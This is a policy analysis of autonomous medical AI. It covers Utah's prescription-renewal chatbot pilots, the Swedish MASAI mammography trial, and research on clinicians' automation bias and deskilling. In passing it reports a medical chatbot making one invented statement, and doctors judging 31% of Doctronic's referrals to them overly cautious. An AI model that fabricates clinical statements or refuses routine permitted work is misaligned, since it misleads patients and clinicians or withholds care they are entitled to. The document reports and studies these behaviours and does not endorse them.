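One way to permit some autonomy is to list the tasks that software may do alone. Zach Boyd directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state law. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), he looks for tasks routine enough for AI to do safely, and mentions diagnosing pink eye and urinary tract infections. A list is easy to write into a rule and enforce. But a urinary infection that is routine in a healthy woman of 30 is less so if she is pregnant, so the software also has the harder job of recognising patients who don't fit the routine.

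A council could instead base its answer on risk, as the American College of Physicians does. Risk combines how often an error happens with how much harm it does. A fair estimate also counts what happens to patients without the software, as the WHO argues for countries short of health workers.

Another option is to ask whether a person can still step in. Researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tried this with AMIE, a medical chatbot that took patients' histories and suggested possible diagnoses before an appointment. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that clinicians monitored the conversations of 98 patients in 2025 and never had to stop one for safety, though they flagged one invented statement and clarified something in five cases. Zero stops in 98 conversations is encouraging but compatible with a true rate of up to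 about 3%. Having a clinician watch every conversation also saves little time.

People can step in to correct an error only if they notice it. A patient whose acne cream burns can feel it and stop using it, but a woman whose mammogram the software has wrongly cleared feels nothing, and nobody at the hospital has a reason to reopen the image. Whether people will notice an error in time is therefore a better test than whether someone has the formal power to intervene. By that test, a council should be stricter about all-clears than about flags, because a wrong flag leads to an examination that can correct it.

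### Retinas and chest X-rays

Eye screening for people with diabetes suits a rule that decides task by task whether AI may act without a clinician. The software looks for one disease in one kind of photograph and either refers the patient or clears her. A specialist will catch a mistaken referral, but a patient who is wrongly cleared depends on the next screening, which protects her only if she attends and the disease has not advanced too far by then.

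This is also where authorities such as France's have been most willing to let software work alone, and the United States is now working out how to pay for it. In July 2026, the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, proposed a payment category for software-based clinical services. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) that 21 billing codes, including one for AI that reads retinal images for diabetic eye disease, would move to a new payment track in 2027. It warns that paying per use for software whose costs are mostly fixed could increase testing without a clear link to patients' health.

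Software that reported normal chest X-rays by itself would have a much wider task than eye-screening software. A "normal" report has to exclude pneumonia, a collapsed lung, a small tumour and many other conditions, and no single sensitivity figure covers them all. A program might be excellent at detecting common conditions but poor at detecting a rare one that hardly appeared in its test images. However, a doctor usually orders a chest X-ray because of a symptom, and can order another test if the symptom persists. This safeguard, which screening lacks, works only if the doctor knows that no radiologist has read the image. A council could consistently accept autonomous eye screening and refuse autonomous chest reports, or allow chest reports only for people without symptoms or previous lung disease.

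### The MASAI trial

Sweden's MASAI trial provides the strongest evidence on mammography, although it did not test software working alone. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to one of two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, the software helped radiologists detect cancers, but it decided only whether one or two of them would read each examination. A radiologist therefore saw every image in both groups.

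In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This is a better measure than cancers found at screening, because a program can find more small tumours without making anyone healthier. They ran a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new procedure is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. HealthDay (2026) gives the interval cancer rates, and epocrates gives the sensitivity and specificity.

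| | AI sorts, one or two radiologists read | Two radiologists read, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI procedure passed the test. Interim analyses had already shown 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers found, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026) reports that invasive interval cancers were 16% less frequent in the AI group.

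The gain is smaller than the sensitivity figures suggest. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, and about 338 and 262 cancers found at screening. The AI procedure found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones were probably tumours that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or not at all. Finding a tumour early can save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have made her ill exposes her to unnecessary treatment. Only longer follow-up can show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

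Even so, the result should mean that safety is no longer a good reason for a programme like Sweden's to insist on two radiologists for every mammogram. The researchers drew a similar conclusion, and ecancer reports that they consider AI particularly justified where health professionals are scarce.

The trial does not show that hospitals can do without the remaining radiologist. To test that, researchers would have to leave low-scoring images unread in one group. In the invented group of 10,000 women, the software wrongly cleared 6 who had cancer. If a radiologist would catch 2 of them, a trial would need about 175,000 women in each group to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards, more than three times the size of MASAI's groups.

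Hospitals where radiologists still read every image can start more cheaply by counting the cancers that a radiologist found on images the software had cleared. The radiologist would have to read each image before seeing the software's result, as in German lung-cancer screening, or the count might understate her contribution.

### Utah's prescriptions

In Utah, software is moving from tests to treatment, which the councils are more reluctant to leave to it. Around the start of 2026, the company Doctronic launched a chatbot there that renews existing prescriptions for $4 each. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about her medical history and checks a pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to one of the company's doctors.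 It can renew about 190 medicines, but it may not start or change a treatment or handle controlled drugs.

A state letter, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sets out three phases of supervision for a pilot in which a chatbot renews prescriptions. At first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. If that goes well, doctors review renewals soon after the chatbot issues them, and eventually they check only a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead says that doctors would check only 10% of cases in the middle phase. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

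The state wrote its letter to the medical licensing board, 11 of whose 14 members had asked it on 20 April to suspend the pilot. They feared that the chatbot would authorise renewals without adequate oversight. The state refused a day later, mainly because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That is a good defence of the first phase, in which the AI does not decide alone, but it does not address the phases that worried the board. Alan Smith, who chairs the board but spoke for himself, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. A blood thinner, for example, becomes dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer.

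Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) conceded much of this. A pharmacy database shows which medicines a patient collected, but not her kidney function or why a specialist stopped a drug. The memorandum acknowledged that this missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to link their health records or speak to a doctor. It argued that a strict requirement would add little safety, because the list already left out the drugs for which a full record matters most and a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It also argued that ordinary care is often no better informed, since clinicians approve many renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that the data from the pilot would probably be worth the remaining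 risk. Finally, it warned that a requirement would limit access for people without a regular doctor, by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah.

Comparing AI with ordinary care is fair up to a point. Software should be judged against the doctors patients actually get, not an ideal doctor with an hour and a complete file. But the shortcomings of hurried clinicians are also a reason to shorten the queues that rush them.

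The same memorandum proposed different rules for different drugs. Flecainide, a medicine for irregular heartbeat, would come off the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, have current laboratory results on file and see a doctor after about 90 days and then twice a year. Utah had begun by defining what the AI could do by task, but found that the dangers of renewing a prescription varied widely and moved towards setting limits by risk.

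In October, the state announced three more pilots, described by Holland & Knight and in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

| Company | What the software does | Supervision at first | Supervision later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla Health | Issues new and repeat prescriptions for eight acne medicines applied to the skin | Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance | Weekly review for the next 400 patients, then a monthly check of at least 10% |
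| August AI | Renews non-controlled medicines for stable adults | Prescribers review each renewal in advance | Prescribers review afterwards |
| Expect Fitness | Assigns diagnosis codes and drafts pelvic-floor exercise plans | Physical therapists review the plans | Less review, if regulators approve in writing |

Nolla has the clearest conditions for loosening supervision. The software and the reviewing physicians must agree on at least 95% of prescriptions, and the software must not miss any "hard stops", meaning patients who do not qualify for the drug. But no missed stops among 100 patients would still be compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%, and few of the 100 may have had a reason for a stop. That uncertainty is tolerable for acne creams, since the likely side effects, as the company's chief executive points out, are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would not be tolerable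 for blood thinners.

Doctronic's early results depend on how agreement is counted. Fierce Healthcare reports that the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of all the renewal recommendations. Only the second figure would meet Nolla's 95% threshold if the state applied it. In about 2 of every 100 requests, the chatbot recommended renewal but neither doctor was satisfied with the information. If a doctor's prior approval were not required, those renewals would go straight to the pharmacy, though some might be harmless. Doctors also considered 31% of the chatbot's referrals to them overly cautious.

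All of this measures agreement with doctors who work for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. Agreement can show that software resembles doctors but not that it is better than they are, because every disagreement counts against the software. To find out whether it is better, Utah needs to know what happened to patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's spring update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet.

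There was even less evidence before the launch. A company study of 500 telehealth consultations found that the AI's diagnoses matched the doctors' 80% of the time. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that Doctronic told regulators the AI's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Neither figure is about prescription renewals. In the same article, one of the founders calls the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but no published evidence so far supports that claim.

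Outside opinion on the pilot is divided. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in *JAMA Health Forum*, describes the safeguards as meaningful. But the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the licensing board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The college itself uses risk to determine when a clinician is needed, so its letter suggests that agreeing on a risk threshold is easier than agreeing on which decisions fall below it.

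### When a doctor's veto does harm

Software working alone would have done no worse for the woman in either version of the missed-cancer case. In Version A, the radiologist agreed with the software's wrong all-clear, so the review changed nothing. In Version B, the software would have called her back, but the radiologist prevented it. If cases like Version B are common, some patients will die because of a rule that gives doctors the last word, and a council that defends the rule has to explain what patients gain from it.

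Missed-cancer cases, however, are a poor basis for judging the radiologist's veto, because they include only women whom the radiologist failed. When a radiologist rejects a wrong all-clear from the AI and finds a tumour, the woman gets treatment and nobody opens an inquiry. Complaints and lawsuits therefore reveal the veto's harms but leave out most of its benefits.

Average accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose that software is right about 95 patients in 100 and a doctor about 90. Both are right about 88 of them, only the software about 7, only the doctor about 2, and neither about the remaining 3. The result then depends on how the doctor uses the veto:

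| Who decides | Patients judged correctly |
|---|---|
| The doctor, who always follows her own judgement | 90 |
| The software alone | 95 |
| The doctor, who overrides the software in 3 cases and is right in 2 | 96 |
| The doctor, who overrides the software in 5 cases and is right in 2 | 94 |

A doctor who is the weaker judge overall can therefore still improve the result if she knows when to disagree. A trial should measure how often overrides are right, weighted by what is at stake, since a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall. MASAI could not measure this because it had no group in which the software decided alone. Utah's pilots cannot measure it either while a doctor approves every renewal, unless someone follows up the cases in which doctor and chatbot disagreed.

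Defenders of the veto can point out that software that does better than doctors on average may still occasionally make a mistake no doctor would make, and will repeat it wherever hospitals use it. Spot checks are slow to find such errors. If reviewers check one prescription in ten, about 22 patients must receive a dangerous one before the reviewers have a 90% chance of seeing any. Pharmacists and patients may raise the alarm sooner, but only about errors they can recognise. This is a strong argument for keeping a doctor's check where a rare error could kill. It is weaker for acne creams, and for any task in which the doctor would probably miss the error too.

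Patient populations also change. MASAI studied women screened in Sweden in 2021 and 2022 and used version 1.7.0 of the software. A hospital elsewhere may have different X-ray machines, more women with dense breasts or a newer version. If radiologists no longer read the images that the software clears, the hospital loses the comparison that would reveal a decline in the software's accuracy, and may learn of it only when interval cancers appear a year or two later. To keep that comparison without having radiologists read every image, a hospital could have them read a random sample without seeing the software's result, and add every image from groups that the trials barely included.

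Some patients want a person to decide. That justifies giving them a choice, but not a ban on AI deciding alone, which would also overrule patients who prefer a cheap and immediate answer. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, plus the medicine, while a visit to a dermatologist usually costs $150 to $300. But the choice can gradually disappear. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín (2026), in *When Medical AI Works Well*, argues that successful technologies change "what becomes difficult to refuse". For example, patients can't easily insist on a radiologist if the hospital no longer employs enough of them.

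Doctors' organisations add that someone must answer for the decision. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability". Someone does need to be accountable, but it need not be a doctor in every case. A hospital that lets software clear images can answer for that choice, as UNESCO's recommendation implies. It is uncertain whether companies will do the same. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet settled whether the company bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

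Nolla's prescriptions are a poor model for assigning responsibility. Each carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it, and discloses that AI initiated it. But once supervision is reduced to a monthly sample, the named clinician will not have seen most of the prescriptions issued in her name. If a council permits AI to decide alone, it should require that whoever chose to rely on the software be named, so that patients know whom to ask.

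### Too few doctors

The shortage of doctors is the most common argument for letting AI decide alone. Dan Liljenquist, chief strategy officer of the Utah hospital group Intermountain Health, expects up to 40% of today's health care providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce argues that using AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions would help in a state where up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural health care.

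The German Ethics Council holds that even severe shortages cannot justify replacing doctors completely. This objection does not rule out Utah's pilots, which do not go that far. But Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, hopes that doctors will one day manage thousands more patients than they can now. A doctor with 5,000 patients and 1,700 working hours a year has about 20 minutes a year for each patient. At some ratio like this, the doctor is only nominally in charge, and the council's objection starts to apply even though no one has formally replaced her.

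The shortage argument also depends on what the software offers to people who have no doctor. Doctronic renews only prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written, and its patients must regularly see a doctor in person or online. It can renew a patient's prescriptions during the months between one doctor and the next, and it can save doctors some time, but it can't treat someone who never found a doctor. Nolla can treat such patients for acne.

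Utah's memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 American deaths a year are associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's other co-founder attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, and that share includes patients who cannot afford the drug. Nobody yet knows how many patients a chatbot would help.

In breast screening without AI, two radiologists produce 200 readings for every 100 women. The 44% reduction in MASAI leaves about 112, so around 88 women had one reader and 12 had two, if we ignore meetings about disputed images. If the software cleared those 88 women's images alone, 24 readings would remain, so removing the last radiologist would save as much work again as removing the second one did. A health service short of radiologists has good reason to want both savings, but MASAI supports only the first. A service that hasn't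 yet made the first saving can relieve much of its shortage while a radiologist still sees every image.

Where there are no radiologists, the alternative to screening by software alone is no screening. Much weaker evidence than a Swedish hospital should demand could then justify using the software, as long as the women it flags can get a diagnosis and treatment.

### Findings that should move a council

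Councils give several reasons for requiring a clinician, and most of them make claims that hospitals could check.

| Reason for requiring a clinician | Finding that would undermine it for a given task |
|---|---|
| Clinicians catch the software's errors | Radiologists who read without seeing the AI's result find almost no cancers on images it cleared |
| Clinicians know the patient's circumstances | Renewals based on a full health record turn out no safer than those based on pharmacy data |
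| Software may fail on unfamiliar patients | Accuracy holds in each hospital and patient group, and continues to hold after updates |
| Patients want a person | Patients who know the error rates and have a real choice choose the software |
| Someone must answer | Hospitals or companies give harmed patients an explanation and compensation without a dispute over who decided |

Utah may soon have some evidence on the value of a full medical record, because the memorandum calls for Doctronic to ask patients to link their records and to note why some decline. Patients who link their records will differ in other ways from those who don't, so the comparison will be imperfect, but it would be better than guessing, as happens now.

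Other findings should make a council stricter. If doctors who disagreed with the chatbot usually turned out to be right, Utah should not proceed to random checks. If most of the extra cancers found in MASAI proved harmless, there would be less reason to trust the software's judgement of what is suspicious, with or without a radiologist. A council that had already allowed autonomy would also need to know whether hospitals had used it to reach more patients or only to cut staff.

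Some objections to AI deciding without a clinician do not depend on how well the AI performs. No trial could refute the German Ethics Council's claim that machines cannot act, or the Italian view that the medical act is always a human one. A council may hold such a position, but it should admit that it would keep the rule even if patients died because of it. If it will not admit that, its real objection is about evidence, and it should say in advance how many cancers a radiologist must find in scans the software has cleared for it to be worth having a radiologist read them.

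## Does a doctor's review catch the machine's errors?

Whether a hospital should have a radiologist review scans that software has cleared depends on how many of the software's errors she finds. Every position described so far relies on clinicians noticing when the AI is wrong, but the councils cite little evidence of how often this happens. Researchers have measured this by giving doctors images or case histories where the researchers know the software's answer is wrong.

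A doctor needs more than the chance to review the software's result to catch its errors. The radiologist in Version A, who agreed with a wrong all-clear, needed her own opinion of the image to compare with the software's. She needed time to form that opinion, the skill to see the lesion unaided, some idea of the kinds of image on which this software fails, and the freedom to call the woman back without trouble from her employer. A hospital that provides all but one of these may still let the error through. For example, good training is of little use to a radiologist who has only a few seconds for each image.

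### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for it by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image is. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting a category, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

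| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. However, Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that 12 errors in 40 is far more than software in clinical use makes, and that the ratings had no consequences for any patient. The table also overstates the harm of wrong suggestions, because it compares them with right suggestions, which help. Radiologists with no suggestion would probably have scored somewhere between the two columns.

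A newer British experiment avoids this problem by having the same people read the same images with and without AI. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) gave 60 mammograms to 10 readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Six weeks later, the readers reviewed the same images with a commercial AI system's marks on them. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. The median number of these that readers found fell from ten (71%) without the software to between five and six (39%) with it. An eye-tracker showed that the readers also fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points per second when the software had missed the cancer.

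The order of the readings makes the result more convincing. The readers always saw the images with AI second, so anything they remembered from the first round should have helped them, yet they still found fewer cancers with AI.

However, the study was small. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the researchers cautioned that they used one company's software, included few healthy images that it had correctly cleared, and tested readers with little experience of working with AI. The software also missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set, a much larger share than a hospital would accept. It is hard to know which way this distorts the result. Readers who often see errors may become suspicious and look harder than they would in a real clinic, where an all-clear might be wrong once in 1,500 images.

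Doctors seem to handle false alarms better. When the British readers looked at healthy images that the software had wrongly flagged, they cleared 39% of them, compared with 21% without the software. False alarms may mislead less experienced doctors more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel. Without AI, the inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, but this fell to 7 when the software falsely marked an aneurysm on the same scans. For the very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 both times.

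Experience therefore appears to protect doctors more against false alarms than against false all-clears. An expert can look at a flagged spot and dismiss it, but to catch something the software missed, the expert has to search the whole image as if the software had not been used.

Readers in the British experiments missed cancers they had been able to see without help, even though nobody could sue them and no employer was counting their recalls. This also casts some doubt on the Portuguese, Spanish and Italian councils' argument that doctors agree with software partly because overruling it wrongly could make them liable.

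### When a second reader checks the first

In screening programmes with two readers, AI could replace one of them. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues tested this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), using images from 220 women, including 95 cancers. Either a radiologist or an AI system read the images first and drew boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then read the images and could accept, remove or add boxes. In half the cases, the researchers told them whether the first reader was a person or a machine.

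The second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as an equally wrong one from a colleague, mainly because they rejected its false alarms. They also corrected errors in 19.1% of cases when they knew who the first reader was, compared with 13.6% when they did not. Telling doctors which marks come from software takes almost no effort, and the finding supports the French councils' objection to storing unconfirmed marks in the archive.

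By contrast, in an earlier experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians who received the same wrong advice did about equally badly whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. People may tend to accept advice when they are unsure, whatever its source. Knowing the source seems to help at least when doctors have first read a summary of the software's typical failures, as they had in the French experiment.

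Sossavi and colleagues' data also show that second readers introduced errors as well as correcting them. With each breast counted separately and human and AI first readers combined, the second readers caught 20 of the 52 cancers that first readers had missed and removed 193 of 394 false alarms. But they also dismissed 13 of the 316 cancers that first readers had found, and raised false alarms in 55 of the 998 cases that first readers had correctly cleared. Overall, they corrected 48% of the wrong readings and reversed 5% of the right ones.

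### How many errors get past the doctor

Suppose software produces 1,000 results, 100 of them wrong, and a doctor reviews them all. The catch rates in the table come from the mammography experiments, which were small and used unusual images, so the rates illustrate the range but do not predict what would happen in a particular hospital.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors that survive | Share of the 900 right results the reviewer can spoil before review adds more errors than it removes |
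|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | – |
| Inexperienced radiologist given a wrong suggestion | 20 | 80 | 2.2% |
| Experienced screening reader using AI | 39 | 61 | 4.3% |
| Very experienced radiologist given a wrong suggestion | about 46 | about 54 | 5.1% |
| Experienced screening reader without AI | 71 | 29 | 7.9% |

A hospital that knows how well its readers do without the software might expect them to miss 29 errors. If they see the software's result as they read and behave like the British readers, they will miss 61. The hospital's records would not show the 32 additional errors, because all 1,000 results carry a doctor's signature.

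The last column matters more as software gets better. The second readers in the French experiment corrected 48% of wrong readings and changed 5.2% of correct readings to wrong ones. Applied to these 1,000 results, 100 of which are wrong, those rates would remove 48 errors and add 47, so the hospital would pay for 1,000 reviews and have almost as many errors as before. If the software were wrong in only 50 cases, the same reviewers would add more errors than they removed, with 49 added and 24 removed.

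This counts an unnecessary recall as heavily as a missed cancer, so a review that adds errors overall may still be worth having. But as the software's errors become rarer, the doctor must be more selective about intervening and gets less practice at doing so.

### Language models and trained doctors

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, suggest a diagnosis and argue for it in fluent prose, rather than marking an image. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors cope when the argument is wrong. Between June and August 2025, they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half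 could consult recommendations to which the researchers had added serious errors in three of the six cases.

The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained an error, so the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. Consulting the chatbot was voluntary, and only about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on the doctors who read the flawed advice must have been larger still.

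Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American physicians worked through difficult cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access helped so little, though the researchers suspected that some doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

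Sánchez offers a plausible explanation for why AI helps more with images than with diagnoses. A radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it, but a physician checking a proposed diagnosis has to do most of the reasoning she would have needed to reach it herself. If this is right, review is weakest where language models would save the most work. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

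Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring but harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with those of doctors who did not. A computer classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the doctors' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that the doctors were not copying the chatbot. But the results would look the same if the doctors had paid it little attention, or if its suggestions had mostly matched their own judgment. Testing whether doctors catch the chatbot's errors would require examining the cases in which it was wrong.

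### Do doctors lose the skill to check?

Even a doctor who insists on forming her own opinion needs the skill to do it. Nearly all the councils worry about deskilling, the loss of skill through reliance on AI, but nobody had measured it directly in patients until 2025. Budzyń and colleagues did so that year with data from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box around suspected growths on the screen.

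*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes how four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and afterwards performed some examinations with it and some without. The researchers compared only examinations without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

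A fall of six percentage points in three months is alarming if the software caused it. Zhou gives several reasons for caution:

- The patients differed between the two periods, and it is unclear how all of those in the later group came to be examined without AI.
- The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how many growths they find.
- The number of advanced adenomas, which are the more dangerous ones, hardly changed.

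One known difference between the groups is that the later one contained more men. Men have more adenomas than women, so this should have raised the detection rate and cannot explain the fall. But a comparison of two periods cannot rule out a change in workload or season as the cause. In their published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues call it hypothesis-generating.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. One of the team, the gastroenterologist Yuichi Mori, had also worked on the Polish study. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

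| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before, so the inexperienced doctors had not learned anything lasting from the software.

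The two studies may both be right. The Norwegians counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, while the Poles counted adenomas of any size, so the Polish doctors may have become worse at finding tiny growths. The Norwegian trial also has limited data, since three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after losing the software. For the experienced doctors, the trial's margin of error excludes a decline as steep as the Polish estimate but allows a moderate one. A council can reasonably treat deskilling as a risk to monitor, but not as an established fact. Nobody has yet shown it in mammography, where the radiologist's task is different.

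Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, object to the word "deskilling". They describe a reallocation of skill, in which doctors who can rely on software to spot growths focus on inspecting the bowel more completely and deciding what to do about what they find. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is absent or misleading. That is a large exception for reviewers, who need those abilities whenever the software is wrong and don't know in advance when that will be.

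### What France, Germany and Italy want explained

Many people hope that doctors will catch more errors if software comes with explanations, and the "human-in-the-reasoning" approach of the Portuguese, Spanish and Italian councils depends on this being true. National councils want quite different things explained.

| Council | What it wants explained | When |
|---|---|---|
| French councils, 2022 | How the system reached its result, in terms the user understands | In general, though the recommendation asks only for "a certain level" |
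| German Ethics Council, 2023 | The system's basic functions, to anyone who may use it | At least when its proposals may have serious consequences |
| Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica, 2026 | Sufficient and clinically relevant reasons for a recommendation | In general, with a stricter demand for decisions that greatly affect people's lives |

The German condition makes little difference for mammography, because a missed cancer is a serious consequence. It matters more for routine software, such as appointment scheduling.

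The Italian committee argues that neither people nor machines can break every complex decision down into simple, fully transparent steps. For the committee, the ethical test is whether the doctor can understand how reliable the system is, where its validity ends and when its advice may be inadequate. It therefore wants manufacturers to supply "model cards", short documents that state what a system is for, how well it performs and what might bias it. It also wants to know who trained the algorithm and on which data, since commercial interests can influence the choice.

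In its conclusion, however, the committee says it should always be possible to explain the logic behind any AI-assisted decision that may have a major impact on someone's life, in terms a person can understand. Clearing a mammogram can have such an impact, and this requirement would be hard to meet with current image-reading networks. The two passages are compatible only if "logic" means the clinically relevant reasons the committee described earlier. On a stricter reading, the conclusion restores the requirement that the rest of the opinion relaxed.

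The differences in wording reflect a practical choice for the doctor. She can ask why the software produced this result, as the French definition implies, or how far to trust it on this kind of image, which is closer to the main Italian argument.

### Do explanations help doctors reject wrong answers?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested how explaining an AI's results affects clinicians' accuracy. The study asked 457 American hospital clinicians to find the cause of acute respiratory failure in a series of written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Sound AI software raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it also coloured the areas of the X-ray that had influenced its result.

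The researchers had also built biased versions of the software, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients because they were 80 or older. These versions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. When the coloured areas accompanied the wrong result, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The colouring could show that the software was relying on something irrelevant to the disease, but most clinicians did not treat this as a warning.

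Later reviews reach similar conclusions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Sánchez gives a technical reason, which is that most explanations come from a separate calculation after the software has produced its result and only approximate what the software did. Two methods can explain the same result in contradictory ways, and a tiny change in the image can alter an explanation. Such an explanation may persuade a doctor without helping her tell a right answer from a wrong one.

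Information about reliability worked better in at least one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The traffic light was based on ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not.

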